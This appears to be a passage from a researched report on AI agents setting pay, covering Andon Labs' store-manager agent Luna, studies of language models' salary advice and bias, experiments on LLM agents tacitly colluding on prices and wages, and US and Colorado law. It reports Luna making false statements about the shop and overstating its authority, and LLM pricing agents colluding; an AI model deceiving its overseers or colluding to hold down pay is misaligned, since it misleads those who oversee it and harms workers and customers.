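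Luna also chose the staff. It advertised the jobs on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after one call of five to fifteen minutes. It turned down computer science students because they had no retail experience. "An AI hired me," said Felix Johnson, one of the first two employees, in an interview quoted by Moneywise. TechFeed, a Japanese site summarizing an article from The Decoder, lists pay negotiation among Luna's duties.

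Little is known about what Luna offered. NBC reported that the only benefit at first was a discount on the shop's merchandise. Many small shops offer benefits just as meagre, and the offer is hard to judge without the hourly wage, which neither The Next Web nor The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* gives. Even with that figure, calculating a markdown would require an estimate of what an extra hour of work brings in, and the shop was losing money.

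People could overrule Luna at several points. Andon Labs is the legal employer of everyone who works there, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company guarantees their pay and promises fair wages. Lukas Petersson, one of its founders, said the company would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision, and Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that the company intervenes only in those cases. A low but legal wage might not count as unethical, although the promise of fair wages would presumably rule out a very low one.

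Luna claimed more authority when it told Sherwood News that it handles hiring, pricing, "all of it", with a board of advisers at Andon Labs. An agent's description of its own powers is weak evidence, and OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) records that Luna made false statements about the shop.

The best-documented decision is the firing in August. Luna had written a handbook six days before it hired the worker. Under its rules, three unexplained late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal warning, and further ones to dismissal. The worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna formally recorded six late arrivals and let the other eleven pass. When Andon Labs then told Luna to look up its own rules, Luna suggested a verbal warning. It recommended dismissal only after a researcher pointed out that the worker had already received written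 warnings. Staff at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) mentions advocates' alarm about "robo-bosses" after the firing. But one of the remaining employees told Pirate Wires that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" (*the first human fired by ai*, 2026). Luna and Mona (the agent that runs Andon Labs' café in Stockholm) had approved all 26 requests for time off and given no warnings over 27 unexcused late arrivals. Luna also offered to lend an employee money.

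According to TechFeed, Andon Labs replayed the firing decision three times with each of seven models. Four models recommended dismissal every time, and GPT-5.6 Terra never did. More capable models tended to recommend it more consistently. In an additional test, the older GPT-4o chose dismissal in 20 percent of runs.

A second set of replays concerned an applicant for the vacant job who had changed jobs often. All 21 runs recommended hiring, and the frequent moves counted in the applicant's favour as broad experience. After Andon Labs reminded the models of the problems with the previous employee, 18 of the 21 runs recommended checking references first. Luna could not reach any of the referees but gave the applicant a paid trial shift anyway. It again recommended hiring, as did 17 of the 21 replays. The applicant missed out on the job only because Andon Labs insisted on at least one reference.

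None of these tests varied the wage, but they are relevant to how such an agent might bargain. An employer with monopsony power profits by turning away some people who would bring in more than the wage they ask for, like the eighth worker in the worked example. An agent that tends to hire every applicant is badly suited to this. The firing tests are weak evidence that newer models may be tougher, since seven models are too few to establish a trend and GPT-5.6 Terra is an exception.

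Andon Market also lacks the financial pressure that an ordinary employer would feel. It had lost $62,000 after four months, but its employees' jobs do not depend on its making a profit. A shopkeeper who had lost that much of their own savings would probably consider cutting wage costs. Because the guarantees protect its staff, the shop is not evidence of what a profit-seeking agent would pay workers without them.

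Luna made a mistake that could have cost a worker money when it approved shifts on seven days in a row, which can entitle an employee in California to extra pay. An agent that doesn't account for this rule can underpay someone without bargaining hard.

### What language models think people should earn

Researchers have run much larger tests of how language models price work. In most of them, the model advises the worker on what pay is appropriate, so the results are only indirect evidence of what it would offer as an employer.

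Cohen, Hage-Youssef and Khern-am-nuai (2025), in *When AI Sets Wages*, gave 60,000 profiles from a large freelance platform to each of eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and asked for the right hourly rate for each profile. The profiles covered work from bookkeeping to web development. The freelancers' own rates averaged $23.60, while the models' averages ranged from $30.72 to $45.77, or 30 to 94 percent more.

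The models may recommend higher rates than humans partly because they lean towards American rates. GPT-4o's recommendations were 21 percent above the human rates for freelancers in the United States, but 54 percent above them for those in the Philippines. Freelancers may also charge less than they would like to win work. The study had no clients, so it cannot show whether anyone would have paid the higher rates.

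The location results are the most relevant to monopsony. Cohen and colleagues copied each profile and changed only where the freelancer lived. GPT-4o recommended an average of $19.07 an hour when the freelancer lived in the Philippines and $39.40 when the same freelancer lived in the United States. If a client valued the work at $40 an hour in both cases, the markdown would be 52 percent at the Philippine rate and less than 2 percent at the American rate.

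The freelancer's skills and experience were the same in both versions, but alternatives and living costs differ greatly between the two countries. GPT-4o may have learned what people in each place usually charge. An employer's agent that set pay the same way would be basing it on people's outside options, even if nobody had told it to estimate reservation wages.

Age also mattered, with differences of up to 46 percent between otherwise identical profiles. Indicating gender with a typically male or female first name made no significant difference for any of the eight models.

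Other studies did find gender gaps. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) ran 80,000 queries on four models, using candidates with identical qualifications but gendered names. Every model recommended a higher salary target for men. The gap was $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B and $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the average of $5,820 depends heavily on which models the study included. In a separate test that stated the candidate's gender, the recommendations for men were $2,408 higher.

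The Next Web reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 is also the model behind Luna, though TechFeed names Claude Opus 4.8. Luna did not necessarily pay women less, because a model that suggests a lower pay target to a woman asking for advice may behave differently when it has one vacancy to fill and a fixed budget.

*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) told models who a job candidate was and asked what salary the candidate should open with when negotiating for a junior or senior post in Denver. ZME Science reports on what appears to be the same research, by Aleksandra Sorokovikova, in which ChatGPT advised women to ask for less than equally qualified men. Advice from both ChatGPT and Claude also varied with ethnicity and migration status.

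The conflicting results on gender may come from differences in the models or in the task. Cohen and colleagues gave the models a detailed profile of skills and experience, which left less for them to infer from a name. Whatever the reason, a model that passes a fairness test in one setting may fail it in another.

*You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024) put models in a role closer to the employer's by having them propose salaries for candidates with different names. The proposals closely followed actual American median earnings, with smaller gaps between men and women than in the real data. An agent that copies the going rate would not add to employers' power, but it would keep any markdown already in that rate, such as paying workers a third less than they bring in.

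No study described here has measured an AI agent exploiting monopsony power. In the experiments on pay, nobody accepted or refused an offer, so the models had no reservation wages to discover and no profit to gain from low pay. Andon Market had real employees, but its owner guaranteed their pay. Cohen and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, and much more capable ones are now available.

### Would the generosity last?

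An Anthropic experiment gives some further reason to expect agents to be soft employers. The company had a version of Claude, called Claudius, run a small shop in its office, and employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. A job applicant might be able to talk a similar agent up from $17 to $22. Most of the losses disappeared in a second phase with a newer model and better tools, but The Next Web reports that Anthropic still found the agent worryingly naive about contracts and impostors.

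Even a job title can raise a model's estimate of what someone should earn. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 models and found that replacing an ordinary job title with an AI-related one raised predicted salaries by 10 percent, with the rest of the job description unchanged. That increase was about 7 percentage points more than the premium such jobs actually command.

An agent that applicants can persuade to raise its offers would still pay different people different amounts for the same work. The extra money would go to confident negotiators and to those who know which words get a language model to offer more. A shy applicant or one with poor English might accept the first offer. Total pay could rise while the pay gap between equally productive colleagues widened.

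An employer can also change this generous default. When Cohen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to take gender into account, its recommendations barely changed. When they added a paragraph insisting that men charged much more for this work and that the model must price accordingly, it recommended 20 percent more for men. The same paragraph with the genders reversed produced a 22 percent premium for women. An employer could presumably lower offers in the same way, although Cohen and colleagues did not test this.

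Instructions can also reduce unequal pay, but they don't always eliminate it. Telling GPT-4o to ignore location cut the pay gap between American and Philippine addresses from 107 percent to 54 percent. A much more insistent instruction cut it to 25 percent. Pay differences by age persisted even under strong instructions.

Competition between vendors could also make agents less generous. If one vendor's agent fills shifts for $17 and another's pays $20 for similar staff, many employers will prefer the first, even if neither vendor set out to build a tough negotiator. But workers hired at the lower rate may soon leave, and an employer that counts the cost of replacing them could prefer the second agent. Workers could also use their own agents. The models in Cohen and colleagues' study in effect acted as workers' agents when they recommended that freelancers charge more.

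### Agents on ordinary job sites

An agent can hire people through existing websites. Luna found its staff on Indeed and searched for a painter on Yelp, though it selected one in Afghanistan, apparently because of a drop-down menu. At the Stockholm café, the lead agent advertised for a barista, read the CVs, held phone interviews and made offers. Andon Labs expects agents to hire more people because AI is improving faster at digital work than robots are at physical work, so agents will need people for physical tasks.

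This report has no measurements of pay on marketplaces built for agents to hire people. The closest evidence comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where so few workers leave over low pay that a requester could profit by cutting the rate for a task from 10 cents to about 2 cents.

Human requesters often leave such savings alone because they are busy or 2 cents seems stingy. An agent told to get 10,000 pictures labelled as cheaply as possible would have time to try the lower rate. Unless its operator had set a minimum rate, it might have no reason to stop at 10 cents.

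## Could pay agents at rival employers keep wages down together?

A worker who refuses a low offer relies on another employer to make a better one, which is unlikely if that employer is holding down pay too. Employers kept wages down together long before software existed. In a paper from the American Economic Association's *Monopsony and Labor Markets* (2024) session, Delabastita and Rubens used production and cost data to study 227 Belgian coal firms between 1845 and 1913, and detected collusion over wages. Pay-setting agents might get the same result without a secret meeting. Each agent could learn that raising pay only prompts its rival to do the same, or many employers could take their pay recommendations from one vendor.

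### Why neither employer raises pay

Suppose two cafés hire from the fourteen workers in the worked example, each of whom would bring in $24 an hour at either café. Workers go wherever the pay is higher, and split evenly if it is the same. If both cafés pay $17, each hires 3.5 workers and earns $24.50 an hour after wages. A café that raises its wage to $18 attracts all eight people who will work for that, earns $48 an hour and leaves its rival with no workers. The rival then has the same reason to offer $19, and the bidding continues until pay reaches $24.

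Now suppose each café's agent responds to a raise at the other café by paying $24 from the following week. The café that raises pay first gains $23.50 an hour for one week. After that it earns nothing, when it could have earned $24.50 an hour by staying at $17, so within one week of retaliation it loses more than it gained. If both agents expect this, they stay at $17, and worker surplus is $24.50 instead of $98. The agents have kept pay down without sending each other a message, which economists call tacit collusion.

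### Experiments with prices

Nearly all the research concerns sellers, who are tempted to undercut a high price, whereas employers are tempted to outbid a low wage. Much of it began with Calvano and colleagues (2020), who used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a table of how profitable each price has been after each combination of recent prices. The program tries prices at random at first and gradually settles on the most profitable ones. Two such programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the other cut too, and this punishment faded over several rounds.

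Q-learning is slow, and a competitor can exploit it. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that it is widely used in real pricing. However, a survey cited in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) found that 27 percent of firms selling repricing software describe their algorithms as self-learning. The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Research reviewed in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) found that where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did.

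Language models can keep prices high without a long training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 in charge of prices at two competing firms. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profit, and wrote notes to itself for the next round. They tested two versions of the instructions, both of which were to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention collusion or retaliation. Over 42 runs of 300 rounds each, both versions led to prices above the competitive level.

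Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices. Half the runs included a reminder that charging less than a competitor usually sells more, and prices were lower in those runs. In the other half, which just repeated the point about profit, the firms together earned nearly as much as a monopolist. A café owner who tells an agent to "keep costs down" instead of "remember that better pay attracts better applicants" could similarly hold wages down without meaning to.

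Fish and colleagues also tested why the agents kept prices up. They returned to early points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The main results also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

None of this proves that a rival would have fought a price war. Tran and Yu (2026) tested that in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* by copying a running market and forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price for a single round. They compared the rival's next moves with its moves in the original market. Even a firm that cared only about its current profit would match 29 to 44 percent of such a cut, so they counted only a larger response as punishment.

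Of nine language models that set prices without extra training, only one punished a rival's price cut. That model, GPT-5.2 with the instructions of Fish and colleagues, matched the cut almost exactly, but only two of its eight sessions ended with cartel-like prices. Most of the agents that wrote about price wars never waged one. This is compatible with the earlier experiment, because writing about a price war can lead an agent to keep its own price high even if its rival would never start one.

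Tran and Yu also trained a small model against different opponents. Against a rival that copied its last price, the model learned to keep prices high but never learned to retaliate. When the rival kept undercutting, the model learned to match the cuts in four of nine runs. Two copies of either trained model earned close to monopoly profits together, but only the copies that matched cuts would have made undercutting unprofitable.

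Workers can end up with a wage of $17 in both cases, but ordinary competition can raise it only if the other café's agent would not respond to a raise. An employer that raises pay then keeps the workers it attracts. If the agent would respond, raising pay loses money, and somebody has to change the agents or the market to bring wages up.

### How easily does it break down?

Real employers rarely use identical agents with identical information. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied these conditions in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open-source model. They instructed "patient" agents to maximize profit over a long period.

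| Competing sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on rival prices | 7% |
| Two patient agents of different model sizes | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Unequal data and short-sightedness both weakened collusion, but a difference in model size hardly did, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Adding a third seller did not help customers, and prices came close to the competitive level only with five sellers.

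Some newer work makes collusion look easier. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) finds that newer learning algorithms can reach collusive prices much faster than Q-learning, though only in some runs. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), language models with instructions tuned for profit colluded more steadily than untuned ones, even in markets not used in the tuning. A vendor that tuned its agents' instructions to lower clients' wage bills might produce collusion without intending to.

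### From prices to wages

Few experiments have competing firms set wages. *Implications of algorithmic wage setting on online labor platforms* (Dawid, Harting and Neugart, 2023) simulates two firms that post wages on a platform using a deep Q-network, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table. Both firms would pay 19.6 if each chose its most profitable wage given the other's, but 5.2, or 73 percent less, if they maximized their joint profit.

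The result depended on which rounds the algorithm trained on. Wages ended up close to 19.6 in most runs when it trained on a sample of past rounds, a standard feature called experience replay, but close to 5.2 in most runs when it trained only on the latest round. An employer buying such software would probably not know which version it had.

The low wages do not seem to have come from threats of retaliation. In half the experiments each firm could see its rival's last wage, and in the other half it knew only its own. Wages fell about as far in both, even though a firm can hardly retaliate against a raise it cannot see. The low wages may instead have come from how the algorithm learned. Something similar happens in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024), where two firms that each pursue only immediate profit still drift repeatedly to collusive prices.

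Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment with language models setting wages at rival employers. The pricing results may still be a guide, but labour markets differ from product markets in several ways.

People change jobs more slowly than they change petrol stations, so outbidding a rival is less tempting. In the café example, a raise from $17 to $18 eventually brings in 4.5 extra workers. If only a tenth of them arrive in the first week, the café has 3.95 workers and earns $23.70 an hour, down from $24.50, because existing staff get the raise immediately while new staff arrive gradually. A rival's agent that checks the café's job advertisements every morning could respond before the raise had paid for itself.

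But when workers are slow to change jobs, collusion also has less room to lower their pay. An employer whose workers would hardly ever leave already pays them little, whatever its rivals do. Dawid and colleagues included a case where workers cared so much about which firm they worked for that the two firms did not really compete, and each learned the wage that was most profitable for it alone. Collusion would lower pay most where competition now keeps it up. Uber drivers, for example, could lose much of the protection that access to Lyft gives them if the two companies' systems stopped competing for their time.

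Most towns have far more than five cafés. In the simulations by Dawid and colleagues, wages returned to near the competitive level with four or five firms, even when the algorithm trained only on the latest round. A worker like the cleaner described earlier may still have only two or three suitable employers. But those employers also compete with employers further away for other workers, so they are not isolated from the rest of the market.

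How often employers set pay also matters. Three hundred rounds take 25 years if an employer reviews pay once a month, but less than two weeks on an app that changes it every hour. The simulated firms needed about 100,000 rounds to learn the low wage, which would take roughly 274 years if they set one wage a day. Unless the agents are trained beforehand, tacit collusion is therefore much more plausible on gig platforms and shift-work apps than in permanent jobs.

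Individualized pay makes it harder for rival employers' agents to keep wages down together. A petrol station displays its price on a sign, but a delivery platform can't see a rival's private offer of $18 to one courier, so it can't punish the rival for making it. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, similarly doubts that personalized prices and collusion would work together. It also found no real case of collusion between learning algorithms, although it predates most of the language-model research. A vendor that sees both platforms' offers could remove the difficulty of detecting private offers.

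### One vendor for many employers

If the two cafés hand their wage-setting to the same vendor, and its software maximizes their combined earnings, it can choose $17 on the first day, without any learning or threats. Coordinating a dozen cafés is hardly more difficult than coordinating two. But the arrangement can fail because a café can ignore the recommendation and pay $18. The vendor would have more influence if its software set pay automatically, or if managers rarely overrode it.

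Most vendors that pool pay data sell salary benchmarks, a milder service that shows an employer what others typically pay for a job. *What's My Employee Worth?* (Cullen, Li and Perez-Truglia, 2022) reports a survey of human resources managers in which 87.6 percent said they used benchmarks to set pay. Benchmarks could lower or raise workers' pay. A café paying $20 may cut its offers when it learns that the median is $18, and one paying $16 may raise them.

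Cullen and colleagues measured this with records from the largest payroll company in the United States, which had introduced an online tool showing the median salary for each job title. They used data on people hired between January 2017 and March 2020 to compare 586 firms that got the tool with 1,419 similar firms that did not. Within the firms that had the tool, they also compared jobs that managers looked up with jobs they did not. Firms got access at different times, largely because of the order in which the sales team contacted them.

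| Effect on new hires in jobs that managers looked up | Compared with jobs not looked up | Compared with firms without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between salary and the median | down 5.0 points | down 6.2 points |
| Average salary, all jobs | −0.2% | +1.7% |
| Average salary, low-skill jobs | +5.0% | +6.7% |
| Low-skill staff still there after a year | up 6.6 points | up 6.8 points |

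After firms got the tool, the average gap between their starting salaries in these jobs and the median fell by about a quarter, from 19.8 percent to 14.9 percent. Firms that had paid more than the median lowered their starting salaries, and those that had paid less raised them. The changes in average salary across all jobs were too small to distinguish from zero, but the increases for low-skill jobs, such as receptionist and bank teller, were statistically significant. The first of the two retention estimates was not statistically significant.

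These results are evidence against the idea that sharing pay data always lowers wages. They also suggest that pay fell by perhaps 2 to 4 percent in jobs that weren't low-skill, because about 42 percent of the jobs were low-skill and the overall change was near zero.

The study does not show what a shared pay agent would do. The tool showed managers a median and let them decide what to pay, whereas an agent could recommend a wage to every client and learn from each applicant who refused it. Many of the firms' competitors also did not have the tool. In a model by Cullen and colleagues, average pay rises when all employers see the benchmark, but the model assumes that employers have no monopsony power. An employer with that power has less reason to offer $18 if it learns that nobody nearby pays more than $17.

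### What antitrust law can reach

Under American antitrust law, employers that agree with each other to fix wages commit an offence whatever effect the agreement has on pay, and they can face criminal prosecution. Rincon's *Why Did the Biden Administration Issue New Antitrust Employment Guidelines* recounts that the federal agencies emphasized this in their 2016 guidance. Such an agreement is still illegal if the employers use software to carry it out.

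The law is less clear when employers share pay data without explicitly agreeing on wages. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) long had a "safety zone" for salary benchmarks, but they withdrew it in 2023. Their January 2025 guidelines on business practices affecting workers warn that exchanging sensitive pay data may be illegal even if it passes through a third party or an algorithm, according to a summary by the law firm Pillsbury.

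The guidelines had weak political support from the start. The FTC approved them by three votes to two, with both Republican commissioners opposed, according to Kozol's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Guidelines for Business Activities Affecting Workers*. They appeared four days before the change of administration and after the government had lost several wage-fixing and no-poach trials, as Crowell's *DOJ and FTC Issue New Antitrust Guidelines Regarding Business Practices* (2025) notes. By February, the FTC's new leadership had criticized them, and Today's General Counsel's *Uncertain Future for 2025 Antitrust Guidelines on Labor Practices* (2025) described their future as uncertain. It is unclear how much the agencies now rely on them. Such guidelines explain how the agencies read the law and do not bind courts, so withdrawing them would not make an unlawful exchange of pay data lawful.

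California has gone further with AB 325, a law on "common pricing algorithms", which are those that several businesses share. Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* notes that the law's definition of "price" includes compensation, so it covers wages. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft mentions pay to both employees and independent contractors, which would matter for drivers and couriers. The law prohibits using a shared algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing another business into following the algorithm's recommendations. Two cafés that buy the same software and freely accept its advice are not obviously doing either. The law does not cover a company that uses only its own proprietary tool, so it would not cover two separate agents that learn to keep wages at $17.

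The clearest recent wage case involves people and surveys, not AI. In 2022 the Justice Department accused several poultry processors of exchanging detailed data on plant workers' pay through a consulting firm. Two of them have since merged as Wayne-Sanderson. Law360's *Wayne-Sanderson Says Wage Claims Blocked By $70M Deal* reports that the company has asked a court to enforce nearly $70 million in settlements with workers and to stop dozens of people from bringing further claims. The settlements show that sharing pay data can be expensive, but because the cases ended without a trial, they give little guidance on when it is illegal.

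Courts may draw that line first in cases about prices. The Justice Department sued RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords, over the sharing of data among competitors. Ticket buyers have similarly accused Delta, United and other airlines of keeping fares high by exchanging dynamic pricing data through a common hub (Law360's *Airlines Hit With Broad Antitrust Suit Over Price Info Exchange*). If courts accept these arguments, workers could use them against employers that pool pay data through a vendor.

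Antitrust law is much harder to apply to two independent agents that never exchange data. The main US statute prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, and employers that merely watch each other's wages and respond have not made an agreement. Parallel wages also have innocent explanations. Two cafés might both pay $17 because rents rose for both, or because each has enough power over its own staff to pay that without the other's help. An investigator who asked for the agents' instructions would probably find only a request to maximize profit.

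Agents that can write to each other might leave better evidence of collusion. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), sellers run by language models colluded significantly more when they could exchange messages. Regulatory oversight reduced collusion, while pressure for profit from an authority figure made it start sooner and reach higher levels. A message proposing to hold pay at $17 would look much more like an agreement than two matching wage histories would. Courts would still have to decide whether the employers were responsible for the message, but Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official quoted by Fish and colleagues, has warned companies that blaming the model does not count as compliance.

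## Is it lawful to set pay from a worker's personal data?

In most of the United States, an employer can lawfully offer one worker less than another because software predicts that she will accept less. National Law Review's *State Lawmakers Seek to Regulate Employer Use of AI for Wage Decisions* (2026) names four federal laws that may apply when AI influences pay: Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the Equal Pay Act, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act. Each requires some connection between the lower pay and a protected trait, such as race, sex, age or disability. Discrimination law does not treat a low reservation wage, debt, a long commute or a habit of taking the first offer as a protected trait.

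### When a pay gap becomes unlawful

Suppose a warehouse company employs 200 equally productive packers, 100 of them Black and 100 white. Its software has no data on race. It uses credit records to predict who can least afford to refuse a job, then offers those people $15 an hour and everyone else $18. Sixty of the Black workers and thirty of the white workers get the lower rate, so Black workers earn an average of $16.20 and white workers $17.10.

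Title VII can make this unlawful even if nobody at the company intended a racial gap in pay. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, the workers first have to show that a specific practice, here the use of credit records, causes the gap. The company then has to show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. It would probably struggle to, because a packer's debts have little to do with how well they pack boxes. Even if it succeeded, the workers could win by showing that it had refused to adopt an equally effective practice that would produce a smaller gap.

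If the software instead gives the lower rate to 45 Black workers and 45 white workers, the racial gap disappears and the workers no longer have a disparate-impact claim, even though 90 people still earn $3 an hour less because of their debts.

Claims of sex discrimination in pay face a further obstacle. The Equal Pay Act requires equal pay for men and women who do equal work in the same establishment, but it allows differences based on a factor other than sex. An employer could argue that a predicted reservation wage is such a factor. American courts have disagreed about the similar argument that a woman's previous salary justifies paying her less than a man.

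Workers also have to discover the gap, which is difficult when each sees only their own offer. They can expect less help from federal agencies, which President Trump ordered in April 2025 to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Workers can still sue on their own, and an employer may find it hard to defend its software's recommendations in court if the software gives no clear reason for them.

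These four laws generally protect only employees, but Uber and most other gig platforms treat their American workers as independent contractors. If the 200 packers were contractors, they could not use Title VII to challenge the racial gap in their pay. An older civil rights law, Section 1981, covers race discrimination in all kinds of contracts, but it requires proof of intent, and software that never used race would provide little evidence of that. Courts look at the working relationship and not only at the label in the contract, so a contractor can argue that she is legally an employee, but she would have to win that argument before a court considered her pay.

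### Colorado's proposed ban

The Colorado General Assembly tried to fill this gap in 2026 with *House Bill 26-1210*, which covered both prices and pay. The bill prohibited "individualized wage setting", which meant using certain algorithms to determine the wage offered to a worker. It covered only algorithms that analysed "surveillance data" and were a "substantial factor" in the wage.

"Surveillance data" meant data obtained by observing a worker or drawing inferences about her, if it related to her personal characteristics, online behaviour or biometrics. It included publicly available information and data the employer had bought. Her financial circumstances counted if someone had observed or inferred them digitally. Data about a group she belonged to also counted, so an employer could not avoid the ban by sorting people into pay bands instead of setting individual wages.

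The bill defined a "substantial factor" as anything more than a trivial or incidental one, so the test was easier to meet than its name implies. If software recommended $16 and a manager settled on $16.50 after reading the application, the recommendation would probably still have been a substantial factor. The test therefore covered recommendations as well as fully automatic pay, which matters because a busy manager may approve whatever the software suggests.

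An employer could still base individual wages on data directly related to seniority or to the tasks the worker was hired to do, including performance and any new business she brought in. It could not use any other data about her. Before hiring her, it had to explain in plain language what data the algorithm considered and how. The employer had to prove that it met these conditions.

Suppose an app offers two nurses the same hospital shift, one for $38 an hour and the other for $42. If the better-paid nurse has an intensive-care certificate that the shift calls for, the difference probably qualifies for the exception. It probably doesn't qualify if the other nurse is offered less because she accepted her last nine low offers. Even if the company behind the app called her record of accepting shifts a measure of performance, reliability would normally be a reason to pay her more. If both nurses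 get $42 because it is Sunday, the app is using dynamic pay and needs no data about either of them.

The bill also defined "worker" broadly enough to include contractors, although it excluded government workers. Its definition of "wage" included task assignments that directly affect earnings, so a ride-hailing company could not have avoided the ban by using personal data to choose which driver gets the better-paid trip.

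It was less clear whether the bill covered first offers. The ban applied to wages offered to a worker, defined as someone performing work, and an applicant has not started work. But the duty to explain the algorithm before hiring suggests that lawmakers meant to include applicants. The bill did exempt decisions not to hire someone new.

A pay-setting agent would also have raised the question of which information counts as surveillance data. An applicant who tells an agent that she earns $14 at a bakery has volunteered that information, so the agent did not have to observe or infer it. If the agent then concludes from her hesitation that she would accept $14.50, that inference would more clearly be surveillance data. A court might have had to separate the two kinds of information within a single phone call.

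Employers that used such algorithms would also have had to publish procedures for keeping the data accurate, telling workers which data affected their wages, and letting them challenge mistakes. A violation would have been a deceptive trade practice under the state's consumer protection law, with possible civil penalties. Labor and Employment Law Insights (2026) notes that the final version no longer allowed employers to base individual wages on cost-of-living data.

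### The veto and the law Colorado has instead

The Colorado House passed the bill by 39 votes to 24 in March, and the Senate passed an amended version by 19 to 15 on 6 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Prohibit Surveillance Price & Wage Setting* (2026). The House passed the amended bill by 41 to 23 the next day. Only Democrats supported it, according to Miami Herald's *Colorado Gov. Jared Polis vetoes 'surveillance pricing' bill prioritized by legislative Democrats* (2026), and neither chamber's vote reached the two thirds needed to override a veto. Governor Jared Polis, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 2 June, saying that it was too broad and that a law he had signed in May already dealt with some of the same problems.

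The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers software that materially influences decisions about employment, including pay. Employers must tell people that they use it. If the software contributes to an adverse outcome, which can include materially worse pay than similar people get, the employer has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's part in it. The law replaces Colorado's 2024 AI law and applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. It passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, as the Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) shows.

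The worker can then ask to correct wrong data and to have a person review the decision, where that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and must not simply defer to the software.

These rights would do little for the nurse who was offered $38. If she works through the app as a contractor, she probably has none of them, because the law covers only jobs that create or may create an employment relationship. If she is an employee, a reviewer can look at all the evidence and still confirm the $38, since the law doesn't prohibit paying her less because she would accept less.

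The right to correct data is also poorly suited to this problem. It does not extend to predictions or scores, so a worker could not use it to change an estimate of her reservation wage. Accurate data also makes it easier for an employer to pay people the least they will accept. If her file wrongly showed $10,000 in savings, correcting the mistake could lower her next offer.

Only the state attorney general can enforce these rights. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. In its budget for the law, the legislature assumed that the work would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

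### The arguments over a ban

Dubal and Teachout, who both support a ban, argue first that it is unfair to pay people differently for the same work because one of them has fewer choices. In the worked example, someone who would work for $10 an hour and someone who needs $16 both earn the posted wage of $17. With individual offers, their pay falls to $10 and $16, though each still brings in $24 an hour for the employer. A ban would restore equal pay, but both workers would still be exploited because they would earn $7 an hour less than they bring in.

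A ban on setting pay by algorithm would still allow ordinary haggling, which also produces unequal pay. But there is a reason to treat software differently. A manager seldom knows the lowest wage an applicant would accept, and that uncertainty lets the applicant keep some of the gain from being hired. Software trained on thousands of earlier answers to pay offers could remove much of that uncertainty.

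Their second argument is that pay set from personal data is unpredictable. Drivers Dubal interviewed could not tell what a shift would earn them or why their pay had fallen. This is a real harm, since people need to know roughly what they will earn before they sign a lease, but personal data is only one of its causes. Dynamic pay can change every few minutes without using any data about the worker, and a wage set from personal data can stay at $13.50 for a year. A guaranteed rate would address unpredictable pay more directly than a ban on personal data.

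The argument from dignity is that an employer should not use a person's hardship to decide what her work is worth. Unlike the economic objections, it does not depend on whether workers as a group gain or lose. It is most persuasive when the data concerns debts, illness or an eviction. It is weaker when an employer pays a commuter more than a local because of the longer journey, though that employer is also basing pay on what each person will accept.

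A narrower ban could reflect that difference. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Floor Amendment* (2026), which the House rejected in March, would have banned pay algorithms from using surveillance data unrelated to a worker's duties, qualifications, productivity or experience. It also listed acceptable reasons for pay differences, including local labour-market conditions and "other bona fide business factors". That last phrase could have created a large loophole, since an employer could pay a worker less because she is unlikely to quit and call its lower wage bill a business factor.

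Polis objected mainly that the bill covered too much. He wrote that it would capture "any technology that incidentally influences a price or wage amount" (The Colorado Sun, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with the bill's text, which expressly excluded incidental factors. The broader complaint is stronger, because the bill defined surveillance data very widely and employers had to prove that they qualified for the exception. A ride-hailing company that used a driver's location to calculate the distance to a pickup might have had to show that the location was directly related to the task. It probably could have done so, but a small employer might not have known whether it qualified.

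The US Chamber of Commerce made the same objection in a letter asking for the veto. Richards (2026), in *Veto of HB 26-1210 from Governor Polis*, wrote that businesses would find it difficult to tell what was permitted. The bill let the attorney general write rules, which could have settled common cases such as location data, but an employer with an unusual pay scheme would still not have known whether it was lawful until someone challenged it.

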